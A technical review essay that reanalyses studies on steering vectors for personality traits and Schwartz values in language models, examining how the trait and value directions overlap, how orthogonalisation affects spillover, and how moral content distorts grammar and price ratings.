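Measured directions for the Big Five usually overlap far more than a lack of space would explain. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, estimated them from a dataset with 5,000 texts labelled high and 5,000 labelled low in each trait. They took the usual difference of averages, at the last token of each text, and combined the results from different layers. The cosines between the resulting directions were:

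| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.37 | −0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | | 0.04 | 0.33 | −0.41 |
| Extraversion | | | 0.25 | −0.46 |
| Agreeableness | | | | −0.55 |

Nine of the ten pairs have overlaps more than ten times the 0.016 typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so packing can explain very little of the table. The pattern looks more like correlation between the traits. Openness and extraversion, which psychologists find correlated in people, overlap most, and neuroticism points away from the other four traits, which people generally consider desirable.

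Bhandari, Fay and colleagues also found that three principal components accounted for 93 to 96% of the variance among the five directions in four models. This is weaker evidence of shared axes than it sounds, because PCA normally subtracts the average first. That leaves at most four components for five directions, so three would account for 75% of the variance even if all five directions were at right angles.

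### Reports of nearly orthogonal traits

Other studies describe Big Five directions as nearly orthogonal, which would fit the prediction that networks keep co-active features apart. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a 2025 workshop study, compared three sets of traits in three model families by effective rank, which measures how evenly a set of directions spreads over the available dimensions. Effective rank is 100% when all the directions are at right angles to each other. It was 97 to 99% for the Big Five and the Myers–Briggs types, and 85% for an ad-hoc collection of traits.

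Directions can overlap a lot and still score 97%. Under a common definition, based on the entropy of the singular values, we calculate that five directions with pairwise cosines of 0.3 score 97%, and that the cosines in the table above score 92%. The difference between the sets of traits is more informative, because packing gives no reason to expect one set to overlap more than another in the same model. The Big Five are fairly distinct in people, but an ad-hoc list can easily contain near-synonyms, so shared meaning could explain much of the difference.

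Averages can also hide overlap. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) reports an average cosine between traits of about 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 in Gemma-3-27B. If these are averages of signed values, positive and negative overlaps cancelled. The ten cosines in the table above average 0.01, but their absolute values average 0.39.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, estimated a separate direction for each end of each trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary". They call the directions approximately orthogonal, but opposite ends had strongly negative cosines. This is expected if the two ends of a trait lie in opposite directions along one line, but the method also partly guarantees it, because a prompt to suppress outgoing behaviour is more or less a prompt for solitary behaviour. "Nervous" and "careless" had a positive cosine even though they belong to different traits.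 Feng and colleagues attribute this to texts in which anxiety and inattention occur together, which would make the overlap correlational.

### How the estimate creates overlap

Estimated trait directions can overlap even if the model's actual directions don't. Suppose a model stores openness and extraversion at right angles, but the two traits have a correlation of 0.3 in the texts that researchers use to find them. Texts high in openness are then also somewhat extraverted, so the difference in average activations for openness includes 0.3 of the extraversion direction. Likewise, the difference for extraversion includes 0.3 of the openness direction. The cosine between the two estimates is 2r/(1 + r²) for a correlation r, which gives 0.55 in this example. A regression that predicts openness from the activations would avoid this error, because the extraversion component adds no information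 about openness once the openness component is known.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used regression to find directions for personality traits. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then collected activations while the model wrote in each character's style. The regression directions for different traits were approximately orthogonal. The directions of greatest variance, which are calculated without the trait scores, tended to align across traits.

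This is some evidence that the model stores the traits separately, but the regressions had little data. Before fitting them, Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score. Ten questions with five possible answers each allow at most 41 different scores per trait, so each regression had at most 41 points in a space of 8,192 dimensions. With so few points, noise tends to push the estimated directions towards right angles. The directions also separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, so they weren't only noise. However, they were weak for steering and had little influence on open-ended text.

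The overlap may also depend on the character the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-estimated trait directions under different personas and found that the direction for a given trait, such as assertiveness, changed with the persona. Cosines measured on the default assistant may therefore not apply when the model plays other characters.

### The same pattern in different models

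If models packed traits arbitrarily, each model should have its own pattern of overlaps, as the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues did for independent features. Li, Yang and colleagues compared the overlaps between Big Five directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen3.5, and found that the patterns correlated at 0.90 to 0.99 between models. In every model, neuroticism was the most separate trait and pointed away from conscientiousness and extraversion.

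This is the best evidence so far that overlap between traits comes from the data. But some of the agreement may come from the texts used for estimation, which were probably the same for every model. Five traits also provide only ten overlaps to compare.

None of these studies of personality directions, including the steering experiments below, measured density or co-activation. So nobody has checked whether the traits that overlap most are also most often active together, or whether the model represents any of them on most tokens.

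### Steering one trait and rating all five

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether removing the overlap also removes spillover. They steered LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, which they call Mistral-8B, with equal strength towards the high and low ends of each trait. The models answered interview-style questions from a Big Five questionnaire, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The shift in a trait is its rating under high steering minus its rating under low steering, so it can't exceed 4.

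They compared six versions of the directions:

- the original directions
- a symmetric "soft" whitening, which was meant to leave some overlap
- Gram–Schmidt
- selective removal, which removes the overlap only from pairs with a cosine above 0.5 in size
- partial removal, which removes half of the overlap from such pairs
- Löwdin's symmetric method

The next table gives the shift in the steered trait, followed by the largest shift in any other trait.

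| Steered trait | Llama, original | Llama, Löwdin | Mistral, original | Mistral, Löwdin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9; neuroticism −3.0 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.1; agreeableness 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9; agreeableness 2.6 | 2.2; neuroticism −2.0 | 2.4; agreeableness 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0; neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0; neuroticism −2.5 | 3.1; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.0 |
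| Agreeableness | 3.3; conscientiousness 2.8 | 3.7; neuroticism −3.1 | 2.7; neuroticism −3.3 | 2.8; neuroticism −2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1; agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2; agreeableness −3.1 | 0.7; extraversion −1.2 | 0.1; extraversion −1.1 |

Steering openness in Llama changed neuroticism more than openness itself. Löwdin's method reduced the largest side effect in seven of the ten cases, but only slightly. The average largest side effect across all ten fell from 2.85 to 2.55. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that orthogonal steering vectors do not guarantee independent behaviour.

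The full ratings for Llama allow a comparison of all the methods. The averages below ignore signs.

| Version of the directions | Largest remaining overlap | Average shift in the steered trait | Average shift in the other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft whitening | 0 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Gram–Schmidt | 0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Selective removal | 0.47 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Partial removal | 0.53 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Löwdin | 0 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

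The soft whitening left no measurable overlap, so in practice it was probably the same as Löwdin's method. The two sets of ratings for Llama still differ by up to 0.25, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

Gram–Schmidt had clearly smaller side effects in Llama, but its vectors for conscientiousness and extraversion lowered those traits by 3.0 and 3.1 instead of raising them. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the method's dependence on the order of the traits. A sign error seems more likely, because common software for this calculation can return vectors that point in the opposite direction, and the paper lists a "signal retention" of −1.00 for at least one vector, which looks like an exact reversal.

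### Why the side effects remain

Löwdin's vectors still overlap with the original trait directions, so some spillover should remain. Given the cosines in the first table, steering with Löwdin's openness vector should raise extraversion by 40% as much as openness and lower neuroticism by 21% as much. In Llama, both traits shifted by 3.0, slightly more than openness did. All 20 side effects in Llama have the predicted sign, but most are three to six times too large relative to the shift in the steered trait. The directions in this experiment probably overlapped slightly more than those in the table, but not by enough to explain the difference.

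The last Gram–Schmidt vector provides a stricter test, because it doesn't overlap with the other original directions. Bhandari and colleagues don't state the order, but neuroticism came last if they used the customary one, which spells OCEAN. In Llama, the neuroticism vector raised neuroticism by 3.6 but also lowered agreeableness by 3.4, conscientiousness by 2.9, extraversion by 2.1 and openness by 1.6. If neuroticism did come last, overlap with the estimated directions cannot explain the drops in the other four traits.

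This conclusion might not hold, because the steering method also projects its vectors onto a few shared axes. If it did so after orthogonalising them, the overlap would have returned, since by the Welch bound five directions in three dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.41.

Otherwise, the model may read the traits along directions that differ from the estimated ones, or later layers may use one trait to compute another. The sample answers that Bhandari, Fay and colleagues published suggest how traits could become connected in the text itself. When steered towards low conscientiousness, the model proposed copying an essay from the internet and playing video games instead, then added "I'll probably fail!" A reader would rate that answer as anxious as well as careless.

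The ratings may also exaggerate the connection. When Bhandari and colleagues steered openness, every rating was a multiple of a tenth, and when they steered the other traits, the ratings were multiples of a ninth or an eighth. These denominators match the number of questions about each trait in the 44-item Big Five Inventory, so the judge probably rated all five traits on eight to ten answers about the steered trait. An answer about imagination contains little evidence of agreeableness, so the judge may base that rating on how pleasant the answer is overall. The judge's instructions in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* also mention positive feelings under extraversion and negative feelings under neuroticism, so a gloomy answer counts towards both low extraversion and high neuroticism.

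The five-point scale may also exaggerate the side effects. Shifts of 3 out of a possible 4 mean that strong steering pushed many ratings near the ends of the scale, where a weak effect inside the model can look as large as a strong one. Repeating the experiment with gentler steering would test this. If the scale is responsible, side effects should shrink faster than the shift in the steered trait.

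The workshop study also found that Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation removed the overlap between trait directions but hardly changed behaviour. This is unsurprising for the Big Five, whose directions were already nearly orthogonal and so barely changed. The result is more informative for the ad-hoc traits, whose directions overlapped more (effective rank of 85%).

### The loss of fluency

Bhandari and colleagues report that steering with orthogonalised vectors made the answers less fluent. For openness in Llama, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 under high steering and from 3.8 to 2.8 under low steering. Extraversion had the largest decline, from 4.9 to 3.8 under high steering and from 4.3 to 3.6 under low steering. They infer that the overlapping part of the directions contains something necessary for fluent text.

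However, the figures for the original directions come from a separate experiment in the group's earlier paper. Openness also lost as much fluency under selective removal as under Löwdin's method, even though selective removal probably left the openness vector unchanged. Selective removal changes only one vector in a strongly overlapping pair, and the paper notes that this was mainly extraversion. The lost fluency therefore seems at least as likely to come from a difference between the two experiments as from orthogonalising. Pan and colleagues compared plain and corrected edits within one experiment on values and found almost no difference in fluency.

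The group's two papers also report different effects on steering strength. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues found that making all the directions orthogonal substantially weakened steering, but in the later experiment the steered traits still shifted by about the same amount.

### Training the directions in sequence

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, report nearly independent control with a different method. For each trait, they train a classifier to distinguish text high in the trait from text low in it, and steer along the classifier's weights. When the classifiers were trained separately, these directions overlapped considerably, especially for extraversion and openness, which also stand out as a pair in the first table.

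Their solution is to train the classifiers one after another. The training data for the second trait include activations already steered along the first trait by random amounts. These random shifts carry no information about the second trait, so the classifier learns to ignore them, and its direction ends up nearly at right angles to them. The method can steer each trait at a different layer, so the shifts also include any changes that the layers in between make to the first edit. Löwdin's method can't correct for those changes because it only compares the vectors themselves.

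Hoppe and colleagues tested the method by raising extraversion and neuroticism and lowering agreeableness in Llama-3-8B. They used GPT-4 as the judge. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Steering | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Directions trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
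| Directions trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

This combination was fairly demanding because extraversion and neuroticism usually have opposed directions. But it moved three traits at once, and the researchers tuned the strength of each edit to reach this profile, so the tuning could have compensated for side effects. To demonstrate independent control, they would have to raise one trait and show that the other four stay the same.

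### Steering two traits at once

If spillover came mainly from overlapping directions, the cosine between two traits' directions should predict the effect of adding both. The traits would strengthen each other if the cosine were positive and weaken each other if it were negative. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran the largest test of this in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They audited 53 traits in two models and steered Qwen3-8B at full strength with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, including the Big Five.

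A judge rated each trait from 0 to 100. Zeng and colleagues call a pair constructive if each trait scores at least 50 and loses no more than 20 points compared with steering it alone. In a dominant pair, one trait still scores at least 50 while the other loses more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both lose more than 20 points.

| Result | Number of pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 64 | 0.13 |
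| Dominant | 67 | −0.02 |
| Destructive | 40 | 0.24 |

The destructive pairs, such as evil with sarcastic, had the highest average cosine, so the simple linear prediction fails. One possible reason is that two vectors in similar directions add up to a longer edit, which may disrupt the model. The difference in length is small, though. For vectors of equal length, the sum is 1.57 times as long as either at a cosine of 0.24, and 1.50 times as long at 0.13. Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length, which would have shown how much of the loss is unrelated to the traits.

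Whether the model strongly expresses a trait without steering predicted the results better than the cosine did. All 40 destructive pairs consisted of two traits that it does not strongly express by default, and none of the 51 pairs with at least one default trait was destructive.

A model can have a usable direction for calmness even if it is calm in almost every reply. The model tested by Feng and colleagues scored 96 out of 100 for calmness without steering. Adding the calm direction did not raise the score, but subtracting it lowered the score to 55. This is evidence against the idea that default traits are constant and held in the model's biases, with no direction of their own. The model may have learned the direction from writers who were not calm.

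## Tests on values

Schwartz's circle of compatible and conflicting values gives researchers a prediction of which value directions should be close together. They had no agreed prediction of this kind for personality traits. If a model packed its value directions arbitrarily, their overlaps would be unrelated to the circle.

### Comparing 20 directions with the circle

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) made this comparison for Schwartz's 19 narrower values plus objectivity (the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view). Its dataset has 26,428 items, each with a question, an answer that expresses the value and an answer meant to be neutral about it. About 97% of the items come from a collection of arguments that people had labelled with values. In these items, the answer that expresses the value is a premise written by a person, and the answer meant to be neutral is an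 objection written by a language model.

They took 200 items per value and estimated the directions with seven different methods, including the usual difference of averages. They then subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one, scaled the results to length one and calculated the cosine for each of the 190 pairs. For two values k steps apart on the circle, the predicted cosine is

cos(18° × k)

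This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites.

In the base model of Qwen3.5-9B, the measured and predicted cosines had a rank correlation of 0.46 when the directions were computed as differences of averages, and 0.51 when the differences were computed from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The ordinary correlation was also 0.51, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in overlap. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, is too low because it treats the 190 cosines as independent when they all come from the same 20 directions. But the match is unlikely to be due to the particular items used, since the correlation was still 0.45 with new items and 0.44 with paraphrased ones.

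Some of the match probably comes from how the arguments were labelled. An argument labelled with several values gives one item for each value, so the 9,324 arguments produced 25,517 items, or 2.7 per argument. If arguments about caring for others often also appeal to equality, the shared arguments inflate the overlap between the two estimates, as can happen with personality traits. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and about half of the items still had several labels. The different mix of arguments may explain part of the drop, because the correlation for the model's raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12.

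A second dataset, which covers the six concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, avoids the problem of multiple labels. The theory puts care and equality in one group and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity in the other. The researchers kept only Reddit posts for which at least three annotators had agreed on a single concern. When directions were computed as differences of averages, pairs from the same group had cosines about 0.10 higher than pairs from different groups. Some structure therefore remains without multiple labels, but the theory doesn't arrange the concerns in a circle, so a closer comparison isn't possible.

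### Vectors that work without matching the circle

Three of the seven methods derive a vector from the intended output, for example by training it until the model prefers the answer that expresses the value. The overlaps between these vectors had almost no relation to the circle, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.12 in the Qwen base model. The vectors still increased how often the model chose the intended answer, by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7 points for the other four methods. The gap was larger in Llama 3.1 8B, with gains of 6 to 7.5 points for these three methods and more than 17 points for three of the others.

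Abootorabi and colleagues suspect that the trained vectors exploit shortcuts that have little to do with the meaning of the values. They may be right, but the linear picture offers another possible explanation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many vectors have the same dot product with a given readout, so two vectors can raise the same value equally while pointing in quite different directions. The match with the circle is direct evidence of how activations differ between texts that express different values, but only indirect evidence of how the model reads those values.

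### What subtracting the average removes

Subtracting the average direction removes anything all 20 values have in common. This helps because every estimate also contains the difference between a supporting premise and an objection, and often the difference between human and machine writing. But it also removes any real component the values share, such as a general tendency to appeal to principles.

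The subtraction makes it impossible to tell how much the directions originally overlapped. If all 20 start at right angles to each other, every pair has a cosine of −1/19, or about −0.05, after the subtraction. If every pair starts with a cosine of 0.9, the result is the same. In the first case, a developer could edit each value separately. In the second, a plain edit that raised one value would also raise every other value by 90% as much.

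A negative cosine in this study doesn't show that two values have opposed directions in the model. The 20 centred directions add up to zero before scaling, so some must point away from others. Pan and colleagues, who did not centre their directions, found only large positive overlaps for social justice.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) identified one such common component in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. Working mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they estimated two directions for each of Schwartz's ten basic values, one from the model's answers to real users' questions without special instructions and the other from its answers when a system prompt told it to prioritise the value. In both cases, GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers took the difference between the two groups' average activations.

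For each value, they then subtracted the direction found without instructions from the direction found with instructions. The ten differences had an average pairwise cosine of 0.48, compared with about 0.017 for random directions in this model. Adding the average difference made models more likely to follow instructions unrelated to values, such as translating a profession in the feminine form. Value directions estimated with prompts therefore seem to include some general tendency to follow instructions.

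A component shared by directions that come from prompts can make opposed values look compatible. Without instructions, the direction for power had a cosine of 0.03 with a direction for altruism and −0.21 with one for forgiveness. With instructions, the cosines rose to 0.23 and 0.09. The altruism and forgiveness directions also came from prompts, so they probably contained the shared component too.

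### Model size and instruction tuning

The next table gives Abootorabi and colleagues' results for base models of different sizes, using the difference of averages. The last column is the average cosine between closely related values minus the average cosine between values from opposing groups.

| Model family | Billions of parameters | Rank correlation with the circle | Related minus opposing values |
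|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4, 9 | 0.25, 0.34, 0.41, 0.46 | 0.19, 0.23, 0.38, 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 | 0.13, 0.30, 0.41 | 0.00, 0.30, 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, 14, 32 | 0.24, 0.31, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.30, 0.27 |

Larger models are usually wider, so they should have less packing overlap. This overlap doesn't depend on what the values mean, so it can't produce a match with the circle at any width. It could only blur the match, and random overlaps are far too small to blur differences of 0.2 to 0.4 by much. Something else must therefore explain why larger models match the circle better.

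One possible explanation is that language models behave like word embeddings, in which extra dimensions reproduce the overlaps set by the text more precisely. If language models instead used extra width to keep values apart, the difference between related and opposing values should shrink, but it shows no consistent decline. Larger models also have more layers and may know more about values, and their value directions may be easier to estimate. The correlation also depends on the set-up. For Llama 3.1 8B, it is 0.37 in the comparison of model families and 0.50 in the comparison of methods.

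Instruction tuning weakened the match. In Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33 with the autoencoder method and from 0.46 to 0.24 with the difference of averages. This would fit the earlier predictions for constant traits, since tracking how values vary together is less useful to an assistant that expresses much the same values in every reply. However, the gap between related and opposing values stayed at about 0.39 with the autoencoder method but fell from 0.39 to 0.26 with the difference of averages. The tuning may have disturbed the finer order of the values more than the opposition between the broad groups.

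### Ten axes, mostly in a plane

Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, so value directions that follow it should lie mostly in a plane. Han and colleagues tested this by combining the two directions for each value into a shared axis, the direction that best represents both. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two principal components accounted for 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared axes. If the ten axes were at right angles to each other, two components would account for only 22%, because PCA would spread the variance evenly over nine components.

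This is good evidence against arbitrary packing, which would leave the ten axes nearly perpendicular to one another. It is weaker evidence for the circle, because ten values can lie in a plane in the wrong order. Han and colleagues therefore rotated and scaled the measured arrangement to best fit the theoretical circle, and compared the fit (R²) with that of random directions.

| Model | Ten values | Random directions | Four broad groups | Random directions |
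|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

For the ten values, only the larger Qwen model fits clearly better than random directions. The close fits for the four broad groups are weak evidence of a circle, because rotating and scaling can make almost any four points fit one fairly well. However, all three models beat a baseline with shuffled value labels (0.17 for the ten values), so the order of the values isn't arbitrary. Together, the two studies support a few broad axes that several values share, but they show only faint signs of the full circle.

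### Steering one value and testing the others

Abootorabi and colleagues also steered the model towards each value in turn and measured how often it chose the answer expressing each of the other 19 over the neutral answer. They report that steering towards a value raises compatible values and suppresses opposing ones.

However, they first subtracted each vector's average effect on all values and each value's average response to all vectors. Suppose that steering towards benevolence raises universalism by 10 points, power by 2 and the average value by 6. Subtracting the vector's average gives +4 for universalism and −4 for power, even though power rose. "Suppressed" here therefore means either lowered or raised less than average. The subtraction also removes any spillover common to all values.

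The remaining effects tended to follow the circle with the four methods based on activations. The researchers grouped the pairs by their distance on the circle and averaged the effects in each of the ten groups. With these four methods, the average effect tended to fall with distance, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama. With the other three methods, the correlations were at most 0.20 in Qwen and negative in Llama.

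The methods whose directions matched the circle best also produced the most circle-like side effects, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 14 combinations of method and model. But a method's average gain on the steered value predicted how circle-like the side effects were almost as well, at 0.78, so stronger vectors may simply produce clearer patterns. A more direct test of the linear prediction would compare the cosine of each pair of values with the side effect for that pair, within one method. When Zeng and colleagues steered two personality traits at once, the cosine between the traits poorly predicted the result.

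Han and colleagues measured effects against the unsteered model, without subtracting averages. They used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores power-seeking and ethical violations. Steering towards power raised power-seeking by 7 to 11% and violations by 9 to 12%. Steering towards benevolence lowered violations by 8 to 10% and power-seeking by about 3%, so editing one value did slightly reduce behaviour associated with an opposing one.

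### When moral goodness affects a price

Benevolence and universalism are related in meaning and often occur together, so overlap between them could have several sources. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) chose three kinds of goodness that people easily distinguish: moral, grammatical and economic.

They began with 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine. They wrote four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set, they added an object irrelevant to the action, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, and varied its price. Moral value was therefore unrelated to grammar in the first set and to price in the second.

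Human ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B, although many models, including the large closed ones, rated the two independently. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.8 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.3 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects. Rare wording doesn't seem to explain the correlation, which was still 0.40 among sentences that were equally predictable to the model.

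For moral and economic value, the correlation was up to 0.73 in models and again 0.05 for humans. The grammar ratings are the fairer comparison, because the human figure here compares people's moral ratings with shop prices. Nobody asked people to rate economic value, and a person asked for the economic value of a sentence about a kidney donation might also think of more than the watch. Some of the 0.73 could therefore reflect an unclear question.

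Moral content affected ratings of grammar and price, but grammar and price hardly affected moral ratings. The linear picture can explain this asymmetry, even though the overlap between two directions is the same both ways, if moral content varies more strongly than grammar and price. A modest overlap can then badly distort the readings of the weaker features while barely changing the moral reading. For example, if the overlap is 0.2 and moral content varies five times as much as price, the economic reading has a correlation of 0.71 with moral content, while the moral reading has a correlation of 0.04 with price.

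Cho and colleagues also found the connection in the activations. They estimated a direction for each kind of value from separate texts and measured how far each test sentence lay along it. In Qwen2.5 7B, positions along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75 at one layer. For moral and economic value, the correlation was 0.37 in an early layer but −0.80 in a middle one, and two other models showed the same reversal. If the network had a single shared feature for "good" and read it the same way at every layer, the correlation would not change sign.

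### Flipping the moral direction

To test whether the moral direction causes the errors, Cho and colleagues edited it while the model was rating. The usual method, ablation, removes the part of the activation vector that lies along a direction. This did not reliably change the moral ratings, so they subtracted that part twice, which reverses it:

h′ = h − 2(v·h)v

When v was the moral direction, applying this in the middle layers lowered the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. The correlation between its economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Its grammar ratings also improved, and two other models gave similar results. Ratings unrelated to value, such as ratings of animal size, showed no consistent change.

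This is causal evidence that moral information interferes with the other ratings, but the simplest linear account doesn't predict the result. If the economic reading contains an unwanted 0.2 times the moral content, removing the moral direction should correct the error. Reversing the direction should change the error to −0.2 times the moral content, which distorts the prices about as much as before. Reversal would help if part of the moral influence reached the rating by other routes, such as later layers or directions that the estimate missed. For example, if half the influence took other routes, reversing the remaining half would cancel it.

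### Correlation or shared meaning

Cho and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's width and how closely its moral ratings followed its ratings of grammar (−0.05) or economic value (−0.10). They conclude that superposition is not the cause. This counts against packing overlap, but it doesn't rule out correlational overlap or merging. The comparison also mixes model families that differ in many ways besides width. Within families, moral content influenced economic ratings less in the largest Qwen2.5 model than in the smallest (0.57 versus 0.73), but more in Gemma 2 27B than in Gemma 2 9B (0.56 versus 0.42).

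They suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, where "good" and similar words describe deeds, sentences and purchases alike. The overlap appeared in both base and instruction-tuned models, so it doesn't require training on human preferences. This explanation relies on correlation, but the overlap could also be called shared meaning, since all three directions may contain a general feature for approval.

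For Schwartz's values, the two explanations are even harder to separate. Both predict that neighbours overlap, that the overlap is similar in different models and that extra width need not remove it. Three tests could distinguish them:

- Train a model further on text where two neighbouring values come apart, such as stories about people devoted to their families but indifferent to strangers. Correlational overlap between caring and concern for equality should shrink, while overlap from shared meaning should remain.
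- Break both directions down into narrower features. If the same features appear in both, the labels share meaning. If the features differ but their directions overlap, correlation is more likely.
- Measure opposing values without subtracting the average. Two definitions with nothing in common give an overlap near zero, whereas features that rarely occur together can have opposed directions. The cosine of −0.21 between power and forgiveness points to the latter, unless forgiveness partly means giving up power over someone.

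### Is spillover onto compatible values an error?

When a model gives a sentence a lower grammar score because it describes something cruel, the spillover is plainly an error. It is less clear whether an edit that increases benevolence should leave universalism unchanged. The two values are neighbours on the circle, and someone who cares more about other people may well also care more about fairness, so an assistant that became much more caring but no more concerned about injustice might seem odd.

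Abootorabi and colleagues count such side effects in a method's favour, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh rely on them. Adding more than two value vectors at once made the text less coherent, so they expect each vector to also raise compatible neighbouring values. They also chose the strength of their edits partly by how much the opposing values fell.

But a perfect circle would be the worst case for a developer who wants to change one value. All 20 directions would lie in a plane, so no edit could leave two neighbouring values unchanged. Raising a value by 1 would raise each neighbour by 0.95 and lower the opposite value by 1. The developer could choose only a point on the circle and a strength. The measured correlation of about 0.5 leaves much more freedom.

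The circle also describes values in general, and individuals can depart from it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh matched replies to the value profiles of 152 real people, chosen for their variety. If someone cares strongly about both power and equality, a vector for power that weakens universalism makes replies less faithful to them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that vectors for conflicting values may partly cancel.

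Prompting may avoid some of this. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh named two values in the prompt, human raters rated those values slightly more present in the replies (4.62 versus 4.44 on a six-point scale), while ratings of other relevant values rose by only 0.01. But the other values could include both compatible and opposing ones, so their changes might cancel in the average. The study also did not collect the same ratings for steering.

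A model's values may not be connected the way human values are. Abootorabi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Kang and colleagues mapped how changing one value affects others in language models. The maps differed from those for humans, and using them to choose edits reduced side effects. So even a developer who wants the side effects a person would show can't assume steering will produce them. The developer has to choose a full profile of values in advance and count any departure from it as spillover, whether or not the affected values are compatible.
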